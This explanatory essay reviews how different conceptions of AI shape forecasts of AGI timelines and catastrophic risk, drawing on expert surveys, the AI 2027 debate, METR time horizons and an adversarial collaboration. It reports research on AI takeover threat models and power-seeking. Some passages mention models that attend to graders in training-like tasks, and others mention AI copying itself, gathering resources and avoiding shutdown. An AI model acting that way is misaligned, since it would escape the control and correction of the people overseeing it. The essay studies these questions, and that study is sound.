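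The same model may not fit one conception in every situation. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suspects that the current vocabulary for language models is holding research back, and prefers to describe "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence a model's actions and may become active only in certain contexts. Højmark and colleagues similarly note that a model might try to satisfy its users in ordinary chat but think about graders during tasks that resemble its training. This matters for Carlsmith's estimate because the damage premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in some situations.

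Putting the incentives premise at 20% is now hard to defend, at least as a forecast about planning. Companies already sell systems that plan and act by themselves, and Anthropic's coding product has an automatic mode with filters to block dangerous actions. But someone who holds the tool conception can return the incentives premise to 80% and instead lower the damage premise from 65% to 15%, because they expect these systems to stick to the jobs people give them. The total is then 1.2%, almost the same as before. The 2026 evidence doesn't refute this version, since none of these models is known to have sought power beyond its task, but anyone who defends it has to explain why that would remain true as the tasks get longer and the systems get better at avoiding detection.

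## How the conception enters a forecast of when advanced AI arrives

Every timeline needs a milestone, and the choice of milestone often reflects what the forecaster takes AI to be. Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 people will be able to build systems that plan strategically in pursuit of goals, and he gave it a 65% chance. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may have little interest in that date and might ask instead when AI will do most office work or speed up economic growth.

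### Choosing a milestone

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organization RAND, list eight definitions of AGI that forecasters use. Along with the researcher survey described below, they suggest five kinds of milestone:

| Milestone | Typical definition | Conception it suits |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching people** | AI does most professions at least as well as a typical person | Mimicry, because people set the standard |
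| **Doing every task** | Unaided machines do each task better and more cheaply than workers | Mimicry, or a large collection of tools |
| **Replacing every occupation** | Machines could do the whole of any job | Rational agent, because a job includes noticing what needs doing |
| **Automating AI research** | AI does nearly all the work of improving AI | Rational agent, or an optimizer where results are easy to score |
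| **Changing the economy** | AI has effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution | Any of the four |

The milestone a forecaster uses is only one sign of their conception of AI. Drexler's separate services, for example, could in principle automate every occupation without any of them being an agent.

Forecasters also use the same label for different milestones. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that extended the definition to "every or almost every task", and its respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means being better than humans at every cognitive task, and the median forecaster expected it in 2030.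 A machine that could do all office work but couldn't wire a house would meet this last definition but not one that covers every task.

Sarma and colleagues make this easy mistake themselves in one chapter, where they use Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe the results of a 2023 survey that used a much harder target.

### Comparing two forecasts

Sarma and colleagues separate the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when the ability becomes part of widely used products. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs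 until 2045 could both be right.

To find out whether they disagree, one has to ask each of them for the date they left out. Suppose they answer as follows (the added figures are illustrative):

| | Capability | Delay | Major effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | 2030 | 8 years | 2038 |
| **Economist** | 2033 | 12 years | 2045 |

The forecasts differ by three years on capability and seven on jobs, although they first appeared to be 15 years apart. Three of the seven years come from different views of technical progress, and the other four from different views of the delay between capability and its effect on jobs. The conception of AI can affect both, but its effect on the delay is easier to miss. An eight-year delay may seem long if AI is an agent that could help to install itself, while a twelve-year delay may seem short if it is a tool that every organization has to learn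 to use.

Asking a forecaster for the missing date is safer than adding a delay to their median. Suppose a forecaster thinks capability is equally likely to take 3, 5 or 25 years, and that the delay afterwards is independent and has the same three equally likely lengths. Each median is 5 years, so adding them gives 10, but the median of the total is 28. The total is 10 years or less only if neither period lasts 25 years, which has a four in nine chance.

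Some forecasts also give a date only on the condition that AGI arrives by a deadline, which is easy to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, provided that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave the condition only an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in around 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

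### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption.

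| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **50% chance, 2016 survey** | 2061 | 2136 |
| **50% chance, 2022 survey** | 2060 | 2164 |
| **50% chance, 2023 survey** | 2047 | 2116 |
| **10% chance, 2023 survey** | 2027 | 2037 |

The two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, although the milestones sound nearly alike. If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the two groups of researchers who answered them.

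The survey's answers are now dated. Respondents gave an even chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics within 27 years, and it has since solved several. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group behind the survey ran another round in 2024 but has not yet published the results.

The averaging method affects the size of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts but doesn't create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same gap in the raw answers. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The published FAOL date of 2116 is therefore the year when the average across two opposed groups reaches 50%, and few researchers may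 have had that date in mind. The same average doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant.

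A preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two possibilities. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Their guesses about which occupations will be automated last give little support to the first. They named computing and mathematical jobs most often, then jobs in science, and both need less manual skill than plumbing or roofing. But many respondents were naming their own line of work, so their answers may partly reflect how people see their own jobs.

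The gap could also come from different conceptions of AI. "Task" suggests a set test that a machine passes by matching or beating people, while "occupation" suggests a person who decides what to do next, deals with surprises and takes responsibility for the result. If researchers thought this way, they used something like the mimicry conception for HLMI and something closer to the rational-agent conception for FAOL. That would explain why the gap appeared in all three surveys, but the other explanations would too, because the questions hardly changed.

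A change in question wording that has nothing to do with AI can also move the forecast date by many years. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a stated probability, and half gave the probability by a stated year. The first format produced an even chance of HLMI in 17 years, and the second in 34 years. Sarma and colleagues describe such effects as 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year difference here. A gap of that size between two separate surveys is therefore weak evidence that their respondents pictured AI differently.

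Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, which puts the median at 2073. Combining them avoids choosing whichever date one prefers, but it hides the possibility that respondents had two different things in mind. The date also depends on combining the answers with the median instead of the mean, a choice in which Adamczewski has very little confidence.

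Writers who cite the survey mostly give only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both. A reader of those seven articles would usually have learned that AI researchers expected machines to outdo people by 2047, but not that they expected the automation of all jobs only in the next century.

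### Researchers who work on human-level AI

*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) compared forecasts from groups that might be expected to hold different conceptions of AI. It surveyed attendees of three conferences in 2018, two mainstream and one devoted to human-level AI. Across the whole sample, the median forecast was 25 years until AI had an even chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. Among attendees of the human-level AI conference, the median was 15 years.

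The groups' forecasts for the coming decade hardly differed. Overall, they thought existing AI could automate 22% of paid tasks, and they expected that share to rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten as AI improved. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the choice of conference affected all the forecasts, but the published abstract reports a difference only for the more extreme scenarios. People may therefore have agreed about what AI could do at the time but disagreed about whether the same progress would extend to nearly everything. The two camps of 2025 agreed and disagreed in a similar way.

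This is weak evidence that a conception of AI shapes a timeline, because attendees chose their conference. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to work on it and to attend a meeting about it. The forecast could therefore have come first, leading people into a field where they then adopted their conception of AI. Colleagues at such meetings may also persuade one another, and people who have spent years on a goal have reason to hope it is close.

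Self-selection can also distort a survey's overall result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey came from a conference on AGI. That group responded at a rate of 64%, compared with 31% overall, and typically predicted earlier dates. At the overall rate, about 35 of its members would have replied, making up roughly a quarter of the sample instead of 42%.

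The 2023 survey was less exposed to this problem. Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach at six venues, told them only that the topic was "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Only 15% took part, but just 7.6% of them said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject probably didn't determine the result.

### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

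The two forecasts from April 2025 differ in their milestones as well as their dates:

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| **What AI is** | Systems that begin as imitators and assistants and become agents with goals | A tool that people can and should control |
| **Mechanism** | AI takes over AI research, so each generation helps to build the next one faster | People and organizations adapt slowly, which limits how fast AI changes society |
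| **Stage it mainly dates** | Capability inside one company | Transformation of the economy and society |
| **Main claim** | AI surpasses every human at every task during 2027 | Profound effects take decades |
| **Later position** | Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030; he later expected superintelligence in 2027 | Capabilities will keep improving quickly, but people still set the pace of social change |

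Much of the apparent gap between forecasts comes from comparing when AI will reach a capability in the laboratory with when it will transform the world outside. Sarma and colleagues say someone could accept early AGI and still expect slow economic change. They call people who emphasize this slowness "economic skeptics" and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the position. But the label doesn't quite fit those two, who also doubt that scaling up today's models will produce strong AGI. The two sides still disagreed when they discussed strong AGI in Asterisk, so comparing forecasts of the same milestone removes only part of the gap.

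The mechanism in *AI 2027* depends heavily on its conception of AI. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research instantly, and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. Research can then go at most 1 / 0.1 = 10 times faster. If people have to do 30%, because they choose each experiment and check each result, the limit is about 3.3 times. If AI does all of the work, the remaining limits are computing power and the time that experiments take. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will expect people to always do some of the work, which weakens the feedback loop that drives the scenario. But someone could also expect a weaker loop because of their view of research itself, as Erdil does. Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism depends less on the conception of AI, because organizations would be slow to adopt agents as well as tools.

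The years alone can be misleading when comparing Kokotajlo's forecasts. He moved from predicting strong AGI in 2030 to predicting superintelligence in 2027, a shift of at least three years because superintelligence is a more demanding milestone. The year in the scenario's title was never the date that all of its authors thought most likely. Eli Lifland, another of its authors, at one point had a median for AGI of around 2031, according to the research group Epoch AI.

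The *AI 2027* forecasters have also revised their reasoning in ways that didn't require a different idea of what AI is. In an exchange with an online critic of their timelines model, they agreed that a graph they had posted didn't closely match the model's typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027. They also dropped one of their arguments for expecting AI progress to be faster than exponential.

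Narayanan and Kapoor have had less reason to revise their forecast of slow change outside the laboratory, because faster progress inside it doesn't contradict that forecast. Their forecast also takes longer to test, because weak economic effects in 2027 would fit both a slow transformation and the early years of a fast one.

### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about timelines to three disputes. One, the capability dispute, is over whether scaling up current methods, with modest improvements, will be enough for AGI. Those who think it will be enough point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. Skeptics answer that language models lack something essential.

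Conceptions of AI enter timeline forecasts most directly in the dispute over whether scaling up language models will lead to human-level AI. Emily Bender and colleagues called these models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that produce fluent text from patterns without understanding it. On that version of the mimicry conception, scaling up a model improves the imitation but doesn't necessarily produce intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a picture of the world and the ability to plan, which define a rational agent. In 2024, he still thought human-level AI might take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer, because he expected a different design to supply what was missing.

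AI's recent proofs of open problems weaken the claim that it can only repeat what people have written. A skeptic can reply that mathematics gives developers an unusually clear score to train on, so the results fit the optimizer conception and are weaker evidence about work that is harder to check. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at how AI performs on unfamiliar tasks, long multi-step tasks and questions about cause and effect. They add that nobody has yet found a good way to tell real generalization from a sophisticated mixture of familiar examples.

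The diffusion dispute is over how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades to get broad productivity gains from electricity. Someone who treats AI as a tool will find electricity the better comparison, because people had to rebuild their factories around it. Someone who expects agents will say that AI, unlike electric motors, could do the rebuilding itself.

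Sarma and colleagues report studies that could support either view. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers using AI tools in early 2025 took 19% longer to finish their work but believed they had been 20% faster. This is a reason not to rely on users' impressions. But because the trial studied people working with those tools, it doesn't show how long companies would take to adopt a system that could do the programming alone.

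The takeoff dispute is about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if superintelligence follows within minutes to days and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano's slow takeoff still means annual growth of about 19% (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), so two people who both predict a slow takeoff may expect very different futures.

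Some forecasters expect gradual and visible gains, others expect an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, and a third group thinks shortages of data, hardware or ideas would hold AI back for a decade or more. A forecaster's conception of AI mainly affects whether they expect it to do research without waiting for people. It can't settle how much a given amount of extra research would achieve, which depends on how hard the remaining problems are. Sarma and colleagues also point out that AGI could arrive early and still improve gradually afterwards, and they think this may be true of *AI 2027*.

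The researchers conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about timelines, but that much remains even when people share a definition and the same information. Colleagues in one organization, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This is the researchers' judgment from the literature, and they did not measure it. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.

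A small study found something similar. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research. METR says people still disagree significantly about what such measurements imply, and some doubt that automating AI research would have dramatic economic effects. The study had only 18 participants, so it can't show how common these disagreements are.

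### What current measures count

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure draws on three conceptions of AI. It uses human performance as the scale, as in the mimicry conception. It requires the system to work without help, as an agent would. It also relies on tasks with results that METR can score, the kind on which an optimizer should do best.

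Forecasters extend the trend with a simple formula, where *d* is the time the horizon takes to double:

time needed = *d* × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

In late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching a 40-hour week would take three more doublings, or 21 months at the 2019 to 2025 average of one doubling every seven months. Sarma and colleagues note that the trend may be speeding up, and if the doubling time fell to four months, it would take a year. The formula estimates when AI could complete a week-long task, but a forecaster needs a further argument to estimate when it could do a whole job or the work of a research department or an economy.

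The forecast also depends on the success rate required. A person who uses AI as a tool and checks its work may be satisfied if it succeeds half the time, but someone who leaves an agent alone for a day will want a much higher rate. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked when AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. During the survey, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 3 hours and 6 minutes.

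Pretraining loss measures something much closer to pure imitation. During its first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is:

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the piece that came next)

If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. Training searches for settings that lower the loss. A forecaster with the optimizer conception will see this as a search for a better score, while one with the mimicry conception will see it as a way to match more closely what people write, and neither needs to suppose that the model has goals.

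Loss is attractive for forecasting because it follows scaling laws. If each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by 3%, ten doublings cut it by about 26%, because 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. But a forecast that extends this trend can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

However, nobody knows which value of the loss corresponds to doing every task or running a company. Sarma and colleagues say that both sides of the capability dispute expect benchmark scores to keep improving. To turn a falling loss into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to assume that predicting human text well enough requires the abilities AGI would need, and anyone who calls these models parrots rejects that assumption.

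## Testing the link among experts: surveys and recorded arguments

An argument may depend on a conception of AI even if few forecasters hold that conception or reason that way. To find out whether experts' forecasts are related to their conceptions of AI, researchers have surveyed experts, sorted the arguments they make in public, and paid people who disagree to work out why.

### Tool beliefs and agent beliefs

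The closest thing to a direct test is a small survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship members made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

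To decide what to ask, Field had a language model extract objections from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to arguments about existential risk. Field turned the top nine into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Five statements define them, and the last three columns show the average rating in each profession:

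| Statement | Cluster | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
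| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who gave the tool answers also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. Those who gave the agent answers were more likely to work on safety, and Field describes them as comparing future AIs more to a species than to software.

These clusters group answers rather than people, so they don't show that experts fall into two camps. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both, assuming the same people rated both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% expected future AIs to be tools and also thought researchers should be concerned. These last two views are compatible. One respondent complained that people attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI and overlook "slow structural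 harms to society", such as rising inequality.

The professions also disagreed more about how dangerous AI is than about what it is. Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, but only half a point apart on whether future AIs will be tools and a third of a point apart on whether they will develop drives. If safety researchers were more worried mainly because they pictured AI differently, the gaps on tools and drives would probably be larger.

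However, safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and the decimals in their averages are consistent with a group of just seven people. In a group that small, one person moving from one end of the scale to the other would change the average by 4/7, or 0.57 points, which is more than the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether future AIs will be tools.

### What a correlation of 0.25 can support

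The finding that matters most here is that people who expected AIs to be tools were more likely to call the risks overstated. Field's diagram of linked beliefs includes only correlations of at least 0.25. To see how precise a correlation of exactly 0.25 would be, one first converts it to a scale on which the sampling error hardly depends on the correlation itself:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.255

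With 111 people, the standard error of z is 1/√(111 − 3), or about 0.096. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.096, or 0.067 to 0.444. Converting back from z gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.07 to 0.42.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that is associated with the other. At 0.25 the share is 6%, but across the interval it ranges from less than 1% to about 17%. A link of this strength is therefore probably real, but could be trivial or fairly important. The published correlations may also be somewhat too high, because Field picked these five statements for having the strongest ones.

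Some of the statements are also nearly conclusions about risk. Calling the risks "overstated" is a judgment about their size, and whether people can always turn AI off is a large part of any takeover forecast. A correlation between those two mostly shows that people answer consistently. The same circularity can spoil the coding of written forecasts. The statement about tools comes closest to a conception of AI, but it is worded as a prediction.

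### Where recorded arguments part ways

A survey can show that people who hold one belief tend to hold another without showing how they reason from one to the other. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for this reasoning in Lex Fridman's podcast, where guests often talk for two or three hours, using nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

They split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into five types. Factual premises are about what is or was true, and forecasts are about what will be true. Causal premises are about what leads to what, evaluative premises about what is good or bad, and definitional premises about what a term means or what counts as an example of it.

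Language models did nearly all of this work. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarized each guest's views on AI, then extracted the conclusions and premises, including unstated ones that the argument needed. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. The result was 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which relied on at least one unstated premise.

For each topic, Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic argument by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk. The models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a "root" disagreement if it didn't depend on another clash. The conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs on existential risk but in only 37% of those on employment. Many optimists and pessimists about jobs were therefore talking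 about different things and could both be right.

| Type of premise | How often speakers left it implicit | Share of root disagreements: existential risk | Share of root disagreements: employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | 32.3% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| **Forecast** | 4.9% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| **Factual** | 9.1% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| **Evaluative** | 42.5% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| **Definitional** | 39.7% | about 4% | under 1% |

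The two definitional shares are the remainders after subtracting the other shares from 100%. Speakers disagreed about facts much less often than they cited them. In the pairs on existential risk, factual premises made up 38.6% of all premises but only 19% of root disagreements.

One pair consists of LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models found three root disagreements between them:

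- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one (causal)
- whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance (factual)

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the causal stories on each side, then matched the two sides by hand. They place the dispute over existential risk on an axis from design to emergence. At the design end is the view that people build AI deliberately, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, and engineers can make it safer step by step. At the emergence end is the view that AI develops abilities and goals that nobody planned and that outpace human oversight. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people.

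Optimists about employment say that machines have always taken over routine tasks and moved people into better work, an argument that 17 speakers made. Some pessimists expect the gains to go to a few owners. Other pessimists think the old pattern will end because AI, unlike earlier machines, can also do the thinking.

Two doctoral students checked part of this process. They extracted the arguments from 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewed the models' output. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, after changes to the method, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation.

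That is a good result, but the students compared the arguments with the summaries, not with the interviews. They also didn't check the later stage, in which the models labeled which premises clashed and classified each clash by type of disagreement. The percentages for root disagreements come from that stage.

### Conceptions inside causal premises

The podcast study seems to count against the idea that conceptions of AI shape forecasts, because definitions caused so few of the root disagreements. Unstated definitions don't fully explain this result, since the models were told to fill in missing ones. The method can also detect disputes about definitions. In a third debate, about AI and human relationships, it found speakers disagreeing about whether a relationship with an AI could be genuine. Speakers in that debate clashed over definitions slightly more often than the mix of premises would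 predict, although the difference was within the margin of error.

But people rarely state a conception of AI as a definition. LeCun argued that the desire to dominate is built into social species, and that people have little reason to give it to AI and good reason to make AI submissive. This is close to the tool conception, but the models classified it as a factual premise. It then dropped out of the comparison with Yampolskiy, because a clash required incompatible claims about the same thing and Yampolskiy's argument included no claim about drives. If only one speaker brings up what AI is, this method can't count it as a source of disagreement.

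The same pair also supports the opposite view. Yampolskiy's argument relies on the difficulty of keeping complex software free of bugs forever, especially software that can modify itself. It doesn't depend on AI wanting anything, so LeCun could have persuaded him that AI has no urge to dominate without affecting the argument.

The axis from design to emergence looks most like a difference between conceptions. Someone who expects AI to have only the drives that people build into it thinks of it as a tool, or at least as an obedient agent, while someone who expects training to produce goals that nobody chose combines the optimizer and rational-agent conceptions. But speakers on this axis also disagreed about other things, such as whether superintelligence is near.

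The employment axis has less to do with what AI is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that AI would eliminate jobs. They differed over whether the gains would spread, whether displaced workers would recover without help, and how urgently governments should act. Like the economists' disagreements, these could persist between people with the same conception of AI.

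A premise should count as a conception of AI only if it would have to change if AI were a different kind of thing and the rest of the world stayed the same. If every causal premise counted, no evidence could refute the thesis. By this test, LeCun's claim about the desire to dominate counts, but his claim that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry does not, because it is about companies.

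Human coders could try to answer this question for a few hundred of the 12,761 root disagreements on existential risk. They would need to read the transcripts, because a summary may leave out the speaker's verbs and comparisons. Until then, based on the published shares, conceptions of AI could account for anywhere from 4% of the root disagreements, if only definitional ones count, to 63%, if all the causal and factual ones do.

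### Eight weeks of organized argument

In an adversarial collaboration, unlike on a podcast, people who disagree have to answer each other. They work together to find out exactly where they differ and what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes one from April and May 2023.

The project followed a larger tournament on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters spent four months of that tournament in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither group changed the other's views much. Critics suggested that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the case for worrying about AI, and the project was partly meant to test this.

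For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 participants, 11 skeptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers began their search with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

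The main forecast was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants debated on an online forum and had one-on-one calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's position. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. They and the organizers came up with about 250.

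| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Median time spent** | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| **Median chance of catastrophe, at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **Median chance of catastrophe, at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **Range at the end** | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| **Chance of AI outperforming people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
| **Median year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2450 | 2045 |
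| **Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. The discussions weren't the main cause of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of the policy response to AI that spring, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

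Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarize the other's best arguments well. Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes, but thought a yes had only a 1% chance.

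Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking this century. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four other questions: how soon AI will far exceed people in everything that matters, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the question about goals directly concerns what kind of thing AI is.

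The skeptics reached much the same forecast from different conceptions of AI. Some expected it to remain more like a tool than an agent, and to affect the world roughly as the internet has. One wrote that "language models are just that: models of language", which is closer to the mimicry conception. Others thought AI could become an agent but that people or other AI systems would keep it under control.

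Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. That observation applies to AI only if AI resembles a new species, which is already a conception of AI and matches Field's agent cluster.

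The groups also trusted different people. Participants considered how their estimates would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said the researchers' revisions wouldn't change their estimate at all.

Differences in general worldview, rather than in conceptions of AI, could explain some of the gap. In the earlier tournament, specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. This pattern would appear if specialists were more inclined to expect disaster in general. But the difference was much larger for AI, so something specific to AI probably also contributed. This may have been the specialists' conception of AI, their knowledge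 of it, or the way the organizers had recruited them.

The smaller project can't show how strongly conceptions and estimates are correlated among experts in general, because the organizers chose 11 participants for their low estimates and 11 for their high ones.

### Rival explanations

Even a strong correlation between a conception of AI and a forecast could come from something else that influences both, such as profession. A safety researcher spends the day studying how AI systems could go wrong, among colleagues who talk about these systems as agents, so the job could produce both the conception and the forecast. The forecast may also have come first, as with the people who attended the conference on human-level AI.

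Self-selection can produce a correlation from nothing. Imagine 2,000 experts, half of whom see AI as a tool and half as an agent. Half of each group are worried about AI, so the two beliefs are unrelated. A survey about AI risk may appeal most to people whose views fit a familiar story, either a harmless tool or a dangerous agent. Suppose 12.5% of them reply, compared with 7.5% of everyone else:

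| | Invited | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool and unworried, or agent and worried** | 1,000 | 125 |
| **Tool and worried, or agent and unworried** | 1,000 | 75 |

The overall response rate is 10%, as in Field's survey, and the correlation among those who replied is (125 − 75) / 200 = 0.25. Nobody knows whether Field's respondents selected themselves in this way, but a modest difference in response rates would be enough to produce a correlation of this size.

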